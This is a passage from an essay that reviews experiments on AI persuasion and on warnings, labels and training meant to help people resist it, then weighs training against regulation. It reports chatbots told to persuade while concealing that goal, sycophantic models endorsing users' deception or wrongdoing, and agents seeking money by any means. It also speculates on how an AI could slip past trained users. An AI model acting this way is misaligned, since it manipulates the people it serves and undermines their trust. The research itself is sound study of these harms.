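A well-trained person should still sometimes change her mind when she argues with an AI. The best evidence for this comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds answering that evidence. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group that discussed something neutral, and had not risen again two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

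A later experiment by Esther Boissin, Costello and others suggests that people responded to the arguments rather than to the idea of a neutral machine. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that 955 people had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Confidence fell by about 12 points for conspiracy theories and 6 for the other beliefs. It made no difference whether people were told they were talking to an AI or an "expert".

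If susceptibility were measured only by how much people changed their minds, the most resistant people in these experiments would be those who kept a false belief. Careful thinkers should have changed their minds more than those people did. The debunking AI selected its evidence too, because it was instructed to argue against the belief, but it was responding to the reasons people had given for believing it. If someone believes in a plot partly because of a suspicious photograph, and she learns that the photograph is from a different year, she has lost that reason whatever the AI's instructions were. She also knows her other reasons, so she can tell which ones the AI hasn't answered.

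The case is different when a broker lists new advantages of his fund, because the investor has no earlier reasons to compare them with and the broker could probably make a similar list for any fund. She should change her view a lot if he shows her that she has misread a fee, but very little if he adds a thirtieth favourable fact.

Both cases depend on the claims being true. Boissin thinks the AI succeeded because it could quickly assemble good, specific explanations. People in Hackenburg's experiments found inaccurate claims about as persuasive as accurate ones, so the openness that led some people to give up a conspiracy theory could lead others to adopt one. The investor should check the broker's correction of the fee against the fund's documents before she changes her mind.

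## Trials in which people were warned or trained and then met a persuasive AI

Researchers tested most of the trainings described so far on word lists, headlines or emails, which don't respond to the reader. In newer experiments, people received a label, a warning or a lesson, and then talked to a persuasive AI or used AI advice that was often wrong.

### Labels that identify the AI

The simplest protection is a label telling people they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. But knowing this may not make people harder to persuade. In 2025, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their persuasive effect.

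In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations in the week before the law applied. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and to hide that it was doing so. One group saw no label, while another saw the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat and a banner throughout it.

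Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave them no new information because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. A label might have more effect in a social media feed, where it's often unclear who wrote something.

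### Warnings about the persuader's motive

A third group in the same experiment saw the badge and also read on their card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal. The attitude shift fell to 6.3 points, about half that in the other groups. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

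People who saw this card reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so leaving early doesn't explain their resistance.

This is a large effect for a single card, but the card depends on the persuader disclosing its instructions honestly. A broker who earns a secret fee won't do that, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

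*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that doesn't need the persuader's cooperation. The warning told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate, may have motives other than informing them, and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. It gave no details about the conversation they were about to have.

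In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or another political question with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's starting position, or took a random side if the person was near the middle. Overall, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference, perhaps because anyone can work that out from the AI's first message or two.

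The average shifts in points imply a smaller reduction than 48%. Unwarned people moved by an average of 8.4 points, and the warnings reduced that shift by an average of 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two percentages probably differ because the AI moved people by very different amounts in the two experiments, and the 48% figure gives more weight to the experiment in which it moved them less.

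There is also reason to think both figures are too low. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, whatever happens in between. Because the AI usually argued against people's starting positions, some of this drift would have looked like persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

The warning hardly changed people's trust in generative AI. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that it targeted persuasion rather than making people distrust AI in general. But someone can still trust AI in general while rejecting good arguments from the AI they are talking to. The experiments didn't compare good arguments with bad ones, and Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

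*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that a government in financial difficulty must cut spending as a household would. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view and was instructed to stay truthful.

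Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. Others read a longer warning that also described political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The shorter warning reduced persuasion by 23% and the longer one by 28%. Of the people who read the longer warning, 22% completely gave up their mistaken belief, compared with 34% of those who read no warning.

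The warning therefore made people harder to correct. Those who read the longer version wrote and argued more in the conversation, much as people who saw the detailed card in the UK experiment reported doing. Arguing back helped people here defend a mistake, even though it looks like critical thinking.

Another group read a more general notice that AI can still be biased despite its developers' efforts, and that people shouldn't treat it as a final authority. The notice had no detectable effect. The warning that worked for Orchinik and Rand was also general, but it described a motive (someone may have told the AI to manipulate you) rather than a tendency to make mistakes. Under the persuasion knowledge model, a warning about motive should have more effect. But the two experiments also differed in their topics and in what the AI argued for, so the comparison is only suggestive.

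### Warnings about flattery

Sycophantic AI poses a different problem because it pushes people where they already want to go. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. Cheng's team also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the human consensus was that the poster had, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

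In the same study's experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that this willingness fell by up to 28% and that telling people the reply came from an AI made no difference. People also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

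PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect.

The harm isn't universal, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a measurably sycophantic AI brought people's choices closer together on average, and made their answers more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the convergence. A chatbot's useful information can apparently outweigh its flattery, so people who ignored the chatbot completely would lose that benefit.

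People often don't notice the flattery. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes 24 people who used both a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Half noticed no difference between them, and many of the others thought their own way of asking questions had caused the difference. It seems a label could help in such cases.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning labels on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each person talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own life. The model had been instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. The other two groups saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong",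 and for one of these groups the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of these last two banners, compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
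| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The warnings made people think a little less of the chatbot but didn't reliably change what they thought of their own behaviour. But this contrast is less sharp than the study's title suggests. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right (−0.09, confidence interval −0.20 to +0.02) is nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen 0.15 as the smallest effect that would interest them, and the interval includes a reduction of that size. The result for willingness to repair the conflict is clearer, at least for the longer warning, which is unlikely to have increased it by more than 0.09.

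According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* that warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions.

Carelessness may be only part of the explanation. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a mathematical model by Kartik Chandra and colleagues. In the model, even ideal reasoners can spiral into delusion, and warning users doesn't fully solve the problem. In the number puzzle described earlier, someone who knew exactly how the chatbot chose its examples could ignore them. The investor learns from a real warning only that some of what she reads may be flattery, so she still has to guess which parts.

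### Lessons about how AI works

A lesson can explain more than a banner, including why language models make mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The control group read a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent about four minutes reading the same introduction plus sections on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

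In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a study of 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended it. In the workshop, pupils practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer from a chatbot, judging the answer, and revising the question or following it up. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

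Both studies recorded how often people accepted good and bad suggestions, so the averages give rough estimates of discernment (d′) and response bias (c).

| | Accepted good suggestions | Accepted bad suggestions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian students, brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Estonian students, full lesson | 63% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| French pupils, no workshop | 79% | 67% | 0.38 | −0.62 |
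| French pupils, workshop | 74% | 52% | 0.62 | −0.35 |

Both lessons made people more cautious. The short text seems to have made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because they rejected many more correct answers and only slightly more wrong ones. Only the increase in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. With fewer than 20 students in each group, the size of either effect is very uncertain.

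The workshop looks better. It mostly affected how pupils treated the bad questions, although the difference between its effects on good and bad questions could be due to chance. The evidence on follow-up questions is more convincing. After using a bad question, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Those who attended also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly higher scores.

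However, Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 of the pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Their chatbot was also not designed to mislead anyone. The results are evidence that practice can improve how people question an AI, but not that it protects them from one designed to persuade them.

People's own view of their abilities wasn't a good guide to how they behaved in either study. The Estonian students who read the full lesson felt better informed about using ChatGPT wisely, but they used its advice no better. Among the French pupils, answers to questionnaires about AI and about monitoring one's own thinking didn't reliably predict what they did.

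Telling people to be sceptical may be worse than teaching them nothing. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse as they went along. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

A lesson about when to use AI can have a more selective effect. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a trial with 592 Australians who hadn't been to university. They tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it high-risk questions but didn't affect their willingness to ask low-risk ones. However, the trial measured what people intended to do, and deciding whether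 to consult an AI is easier than judging its answer.

Some training is meant to change the AI's behaviour instead of the user's judgement. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by usefulness in a survival scenario, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o, and then give a final ranking. People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes.

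Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to watch for unearned agreement, keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, GPT-4o was much less likely to put items in the same wrong positions as the participants had in the second group than in the first (odds ratio 0.26, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it carried over just as large a share of the second group's mistakes overall, and their final rankings were no more accurate.

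The second group started out with more of a related kind of copying, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal. Because everyone had some training, the experiment can't show whether the general video helped.

### Playing the part of an AI in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for training, as opposed to warnings. It presents LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model going through training. The player first predicts the next word in a text, then imitates example answers, and finally learns to choose the answers that people are likely to prefer. The tutorial also includes examples of manipulation, in which players produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details.

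The researchers randomly assigned 274 people to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI agents based on GPT-4o. The first asked for donations to Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". An agent succeeded if the person agreed to pay or picked a hotel it was promoting.

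The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). The 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.99, so the benefit could be very large or almost zero. Leaving out of the analysis which agent people met narrows the interval only slightly, to 0.35 to 0.96. The result could have been non-significant if a handful of decisions had been different.

Participants met the agent soon after the tutorial, and Fan and colleagues didn't test them again later. Participants knew the payments weren't real, although they were told to treat them as real. The trial also can't show how well the tutorial would work against the much more capable models than GPT-4o that are now available.

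It's also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. If it protected people by teaching them about AI, those who knew more about AI afterward should have been harder to persuade. The tutorial did raise people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings didn't predict whether an agent persuaded them. Trust in AI doesn't explain the result either, because it fell by a similar amount in both groups.

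The examples of manipulation may have produced the effect, since the history video contained nothing comparable. LLMimic would then be a kind of inoculation. To find out whether playing the role of a language model adds anything, researchers would need to compare the tutorial with an ordinary lesson that used the same examples.

The agents' success rates fell in all three scenarios, including the appeal for Save the Children, though the study was too small to support firm conclusions about any one scenario. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether honest or manipulative. They also point to some signs of discernment: among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61).

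These averages leave out everyone who refused. If the tutorial led people who would have given small amounts to the charity to refuse instead, the average gift would rise without anyone becoming more generous. People who had done the tutorial also rated the hotel agent as more truthful, which Fan and colleagues see as encouraging because they class that agent as ethical. But the agent often used biased information and appeals to scarcity, so trusting it more isn't clearly a sign of good judgement.

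### Why the results differ

We can't tell from these trials whether practice works better than a warning, because researchers didn't compare the two directly. The evidence is stronger for warnings about motive, which were tested on thousands of people, but the researchers measured attitudes. The tutorial affected people's choices, but the study was much smaller and the result only just reached significance.

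Whether the AI pushes people towards or away from what they already prefer may matter more. In the experiments where warnings worked best, the AI was trying to change people's minds, so they could resist by keeping the views they had. Someone asked for money can also resist by doing nothing. But to resist an AI that flatters them about a quarrel, people have to accept that they may have been wrong, and perhaps apologise. A warning gives people a reason to do what they already prefer in the first two cases, but not in the third. This would also explain why warnings helped people hold on to economic misconceptions.

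Attitudes and choices are also different outcomes. People can easily move a slider slightly less far after reading a warning, and may do so partly to avoid looking gullible. Orchinik and Rand included a choice between two organisations for a $100 donation in their first experiment, but combined it with four attitude questions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that telling people about AI involvement often changes how they evaluate content more than whether they select or share it. Labels on advertisements showed a similar pattern, with no detectable effect on what people intended to buy.

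Almost all these trials tested people while the warning or lesson was fresh, often with a banner still on the screen. The exception was the French workshop, where the delay was only two days. In the older experiments on forewarning, a short distraction removed people's resistance, so a warning that the investor read last month may not protect her today.

The persuasion in these trials is also unrealistic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used either an ordinary chatbot or one secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks, the secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

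The main reason was that the subject rarely came up. This suggests that one-off experiments exaggerate the danger of political persuasion in everyday chats. It's less reassuring for the investor, because she brings up funds herself.

### Why people can distrust an AI and still follow it

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for why their warnings changed people's view of the AI more than they changed its influence. The first is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. Their warning labels didn't reduce that feeling. This fits research showing that insincere compliments can leave a favourable impression even on people who see through them. It also fits the UK experiment, where the warning that halved persuasion also made the chatbot seem colder. But that chatbot was arguing for a policy rather than taking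 people's side in a quarrel, so the loss of warmth may not be why persuasion fell.

A second possibility is that people don't think the warning applies to them. In the research on fake authorities, students resisted best after seeing that a fake authority had fooled them, and a general statement that they were vulnerable helped much less. A banner about flattery is more like the general statement. A better test might have a chatbot praise someone's side of a quarrel, then show them that it had praised the other person's side just as warmly.

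The third explanation is that a warning makes people think they understand the AI better than they do, which makes them more willing to rely on it. The trials here support this explanation least, because the Estonian students felt better informed after their lesson but didn't rely on ChatGPT more.

There are also simpler explanations for the gap. Someone who reads a flattery warning learns that the chatbot may agree with her when she's wrong, but not whether she is wrong this time. If she ignores the chatbot completely, she has only her own version of the quarrel, which probably already favoured her. Part of the gap may also come from participants guessing how they were supposed to answer when a researcher asked if the chatbot was objective, since they had just spent eight turns under a banner about flattery.

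Lack of effort doesn't seem to fully explain why people follow bad AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from an AI that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% for people without the AI. Even when paid, many kept following bad advice, including some who would have answered correctly on their own.

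## The argument for relying on individual resilience, premise by premise

The mixed results of training and warnings in these trials don't by themselves settle whether societies should rely on them. Laws, filters and safer AI models also have gaps, and some people think the best protection is still a person's own ability to resist persuasion.

### The case for relying on individuals

No law or filter covers every persuader. A government can make an honest company disclose what its chatbot is selling, but a fraudster running a downloaded model will ignore the law. Researchers have already made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A filter on one app does nothing once the conversation moves to another, but the investor can use her own judgement on every app and every phone call.

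Training also leaves the individual in charge. With a filter, another person or company decides what to block, and they will make mistakes and may have interests of their own. Training takes little money or time. Short inoculation videos have cost about five cents a view, and the tutorial in which people play a language model takes about 15 minutes.

Shemesh, in *The Next Layer of Self-Defense We Are Ignoring*, argues by analogy with physical self-defence, which he teaches in New York. Someone who misreads an attacker's intentions is in danger before the fight starts, and he thinks the same is true of someone who accepts a story before examining it. He would train people to notice when somebody is shaping what they believe, and to slow down. He complains that the debate about AI is mostly about regulation and tools, because he thinks "no system can replace the ability to think clearly under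 pressure".

The futurist Tracey Follows makes a related point in *Cultivating Human Agency*, a set of essays from a 2026 survey of experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. Follows argues that AI gives people answers but not understanding, and so describes thinking about one's own thinking as "a form of self-defence". But Follows also wants people to have the power to challenge and override automated decisions, which training cannot give them.

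According to the Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), most of the 386 experts surveyed thought that individual "grit" and personal adaptation wouldn't be enough, and they wanted institutions to take the lead. Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote that individuals can't realistically find the bias, error and misuse in complex systems on their own, and need courts and regulators to do it. Alison Poltock of AI Commons rejected reducing resilience to grit or mindfulness.

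The survey is a better guide to the arguments than to what experts in general believe, because the Center invited participants and encouraged them to share the link (*Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 2026). The questions also covered far more than persuasion, including jobs and loneliness.

Two essays in the Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* explain why relying on individuals might be unfair as well as ineffective. Stefaan Verhulst objects to telling people to control their use of technologies that companies have designed to be hard to resist. Fernando Barrio argues that resilience will be fragile and very unequal unless it is "institutional, legal and collective", because countries with weak institutions will have little say over the AI they import. But Barrio's point can also support training, because a free course on a phone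 may be the only help available to someone in a country with no effective regulator.

Few people on either side want only training or only regulation. They disagree about how much weight training can bear, and for it to bear most of the weight, five things have to be true:

- It works on the people who get it.
- It carries over to methods they haven't practised against.
- It lasts until they need it.
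- It keeps working as persuaders improve.
- Its costs are acceptable.

### Does it work, carry over and last?

Training and warnings work to some extent, though less reliably against flattery. It's still unclear whether they make people better judges or just more stubborn.

Komissarov, who favours inoculation against AI's distortions, isn't sure that short lessons are enough. Komissarov's teaching experience suggests that students may need longer practice, such as handing in work that an AI wrote and facing the consequences.

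The studies of fake authorities and election rumours found that what people learn carries over to new examples. But a new example of a familiar trick is much easier to spot than a new trick. For example, a student who can tell an actor in a white coat from a doctor has no particular advantage against a broker who quotes real experts selectively.

The role-playing tutorial is better evidence of wider transfer, because its examples were about losing weight, while the AI agents people met afterwards asked for money or promoted hotels. But the agents could still use the emotional appeals and personal details that the tutorial had demonstrated. None of the trials showed that people can learn to sort good claims from bad ones as fast as an AI produces them.

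Flattery is harder still, because users are unlikely to notice it as it happens, according to *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Komissarov adds that a sycophantic chatbot flatters users because its answers are optimised for their approval, not because it is deliberately manipulating them. An investor who has learned to look for a persuader's hidden motive may find none and relax.

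It's also doubtful that training lasts, since the effects of inoculation fade and most trials with persuasive AI tested people straight away. Refreshers would help, and 15 minutes a month comes to only three hours a year. But people have to pay attention, and many of the hospital employees in the phishing trial didn't.

Someone can also remember a lesson but be too tired to use it. In another of the Imagining the Digital Future Center essays, Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation, predicts that many people will cope with AI through "cognitive triage", thinking hard about a few things and going along with the rest. This is a sensible way to get through a busy day, but it lets a persuader influence people on whatever they have stopped thinking about.

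### Stronger and more persistent persuaders

Fan and colleagues estimated that their tutorial multiplied the odds of giving in by 0.58. We can calculate how the effect of training might change as AI improves if we assume that this odds ratio is the same for every persuader, which nobody has tested.

An untrained investor with a 30% chance of giving in has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by 0.58 to give 0.25, which is a 20% chance. If a better broker convinces 90% of untrained people, the odds are 0.90 ÷ 0.10, or 9. Training reduces them to 5.2, which is still an 84% chance.

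| Chance of giving in, untrained | Chance of giving in, trained |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 99% | 98% |

On this assumption, training helps most, by about 14 percentage points, when an untrained person has slightly more than an even chance of giving in. It helps very little against a persuader who nearly always succeeds. A small improvement in a broker's persuasiveness can also cancel the benefit. Once he can convince 42% of untrained people instead of 30%, he convinces 30% of trained people, the same share he convinced before the training and his improvement.

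The figure of 0.58 is uncertain too. Across its 95% confidence interval (0.34 to 0.99), training would reduce a 30% chance to between 13% and just under 30%, and a 90% chance to between 75% and just under 90%.

A broker who fails can also try again. Suppose he has a 5% chance of persuading an untrained investor at each attempt, and no attempt affects the others. The investor has a 60% chance of resisting ten attempts in a row (0.95 to the tenth power), so the broker has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Training the investor lowers the broker's chance to about 3% per attempt and 26% over ten attempts.

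| Attempts | Succeeds at least once, untrained | Succeeds at least once, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

Real attempts do affect one another. People may become warier with experience, as the quiz players did with Claude, or they may wear down. People also differ in how easily they are persuaded. If half of them never gave in and the rest had a 10% chance of giving in each time, the average would still be 5% per attempt, but only 33% of untrained people would give in over ten attempts.

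The constant odds ratio is also only an illustration. Training might work better than it implies if stronger persuaders relied more on tactics the course covers. If persuasion has a ceiling well below 90%, as some sceptics expect, the cases in the worst rows of the first table would never occur.

But a persuader can also adapt to the training. An AI could avoid every tactic in a published course. It could praise the investor for being careful and offer to help her check its figures, using sources it had chosen. Its developers could test thousands of approaches on simulated investors who had taken the course, in less time than a teacher needs to revise one lesson. The odds ratio would then move towards 1, and could even rise above 1 if the training had taught her to trust the wrong signs.

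### What training costs

Training can make people reject honest advice, which matters more when more of the advice they get is honest. Suppose an untrained investor picks the best fund 85% of the time after talking to an honest broker and 40% after talking to a dishonest one. Training makes her more suspicious of both, so the figures become 80% and 50%.

If one broker in 20 is dishonest, training lowers her overall chance of picking the best fund from about 83% to 79%. If half are dishonest, it raises her chance from 62.5% to 65%. Training makes no difference to her overall chance when a third of brokers are dishonest.

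This treats all mistakes as equally bad, but she might lose her savings by believing a dishonest broker and only miss a slightly better return by ignoring an honest one. If the first mistake costs ten times as much as the second, the training is worth having once about one broker in 21 is dishonest. General suspicion therefore makes more sense for large, irreversible decisions than for everyday questions to a chatbot.

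Everyday AI advice seems to have some value, even when the chatbot flatters the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or estimating a tax bill. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided on their own or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning.

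Despite this, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. Where there was a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

The likely explanation is that people learned something useful from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. Their choices converged more when the chatbot gave more objective facts, but not when the conversation lasted longer, so extra thinking time doesn't seem to be the reason. Choices also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. Perhaps ordinary experience teaches people how much flattery to expect, though frequent users could differ in other ways.

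An accuracy gain of 0.12 is small, and this chatbot had no hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't show that people can safely listen to a dishonest broker.

Another risk, raised by Ibrahim and colleagues, is that warnings may make people feel protected when they aren't. Even training that works could make people overconfident. In the example with a 3% chance per attempt, a trained investor who feels confident enough to take 17 calls instead of 10 has a 40% chance of giving in at least once, the same as if she had never trained.

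### Rules that don't depend on spotting manipulation

Most training asks people to notice something, such as a tactic, a motive or a doubt. A fixed rule doesn't depend on this because the person applies it every time, even when nothing seems wrong.

The simplest rule is to spend less time with persuaders. If each conversation has a 5% chance of making someone give in, cutting ten conversations to three reduces the chance of giving in at least once from 40% to 14%, compared with 26% for training alone. Doing both reduces it to about 9%. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) suggests that AI products should offer timers, session limits and scheduled breaks for people who want them. It also found that people who depend on a chatbot often don't recognise it, so the people who most need a timer may be less likely than others to set one.

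Avoiding AI altogether is much harder. Mel Sellick, a psychologist whose essay appears in the Imagining the Digital Future Center collection, points out that AI is now built into workplaces, schools and government services, and that avoiding it puts people at a disadvantage. Sellick adds that even a message from a colleague may come from an AI. A narrower rule, such as never discussing investments with a seller's chatbot, is easier to keep and has fewer drawbacks.

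Another rule is to decide before hearing the AI's advice, as the investor does if she ranks the funds before the call. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this and delaying the AI's recommendation among the methods researchers have tried for reducing over-reliance on AI. Explanations of how the AI reached its answer don't reduce over-reliance on their own, which makes sense because the person has to evaluate the explanation too.

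*Ask don't tell* (2026) supports the advice to keep her favourite fund out of the question. Having a model turn a user's statement into a question before answering made it significantly less sycophantic, and worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic.

A training course can consist of fixed rules alone. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions a randomised trial of 151 people in which a lesson called "Think First, Verify Always" improved "cognitive security" by 7.9% overall. But nobody can verify everything a chatbot writes, so people still have to use their judgement to decide what to verify.

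Waiting a day before investing is probably the best of these rules for our investor, since the delay protects her from false deadlines and she loses little by it. But the AI's arguments may be just as convincing the next day.

A persuader can also argue against the rule. The broker might agree that waiting is wise in general, then argue that today is an exception. The Manifold writer had promised in public to hold out for a month and still gave in. A rule doesn't require her to detect manipulation, but she has to keep it while a skilled persuader gives her reasons to break it.

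### Refusing to update

A stricter rule is to stop changing one's mind in response to arguments one can't check. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox books on ancient history and found them obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. When he read other cranks, he found their theories just as convincing, but they contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field. He decided to believe the archaeology professors and ignore everyone else, however convincing they sounded.

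This can be the right response to the evidence, even though it sounds closed-minded. If arguments for false claims are as convincing as arguments for true ones, the listener learns nothing from finding an argument convincing. Suppose an AI can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If the investor thought a claim was 10% likely, hearing a convincing case for it should raise her estimate only to 10.5%.

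The better a persuader is at arguing for any position, the less weight we should give its arguments. This rule has an advantage over most training because a person can follow it without being cleverer than the AI, as long as she recognises that she isn't.

*Biased information as anti-information* explains that when someone has filtered the evidence, a point in favour of a belief can even be a reason to doubt it. Suppose brokers always use their best argument, and have a strong one for 80% of good funds and 30% of bad ones. If a broker offers her only a weak argument, the fund is probably bad, and her estimate that it's good should fall from 50% to 22%. This reasoning is less useful against a superhuman persuader, which would seldom lack a strong-sounding argument. It's also a dangerous habit, because someone who treats every argument against her view as support for it can never find out that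 she is wrong.

Alexander's rule has a similar drawback, which he accepts. People who never learned this helplessness are more likely to join a terrorist group or fall for quack medicine, but he thinks they're also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is false. He uses the rule only in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

The rule also preserves whatever a person believed first, including conspiracy theories, although limiting it to claims that can't be checked reduces this problem. The investor still has to choose a fund. If she ignores the broker, she needs some other guide, as Alexander needed the professors, and it has to be one the AI hasn't influenced.

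Refusing to listen can also turn into dogmatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a puzzle that Saul Kripke presented in 1972 and Gilbert Harman published in 1973. Suppose the investor knows that the high-fee fund is the worse choice. Any evidence in its favour must then be misleading, because it supports something false. Since she should ignore evidence she knows is misleading, she can ignore anything anyone ever tells her in favour of the fund.

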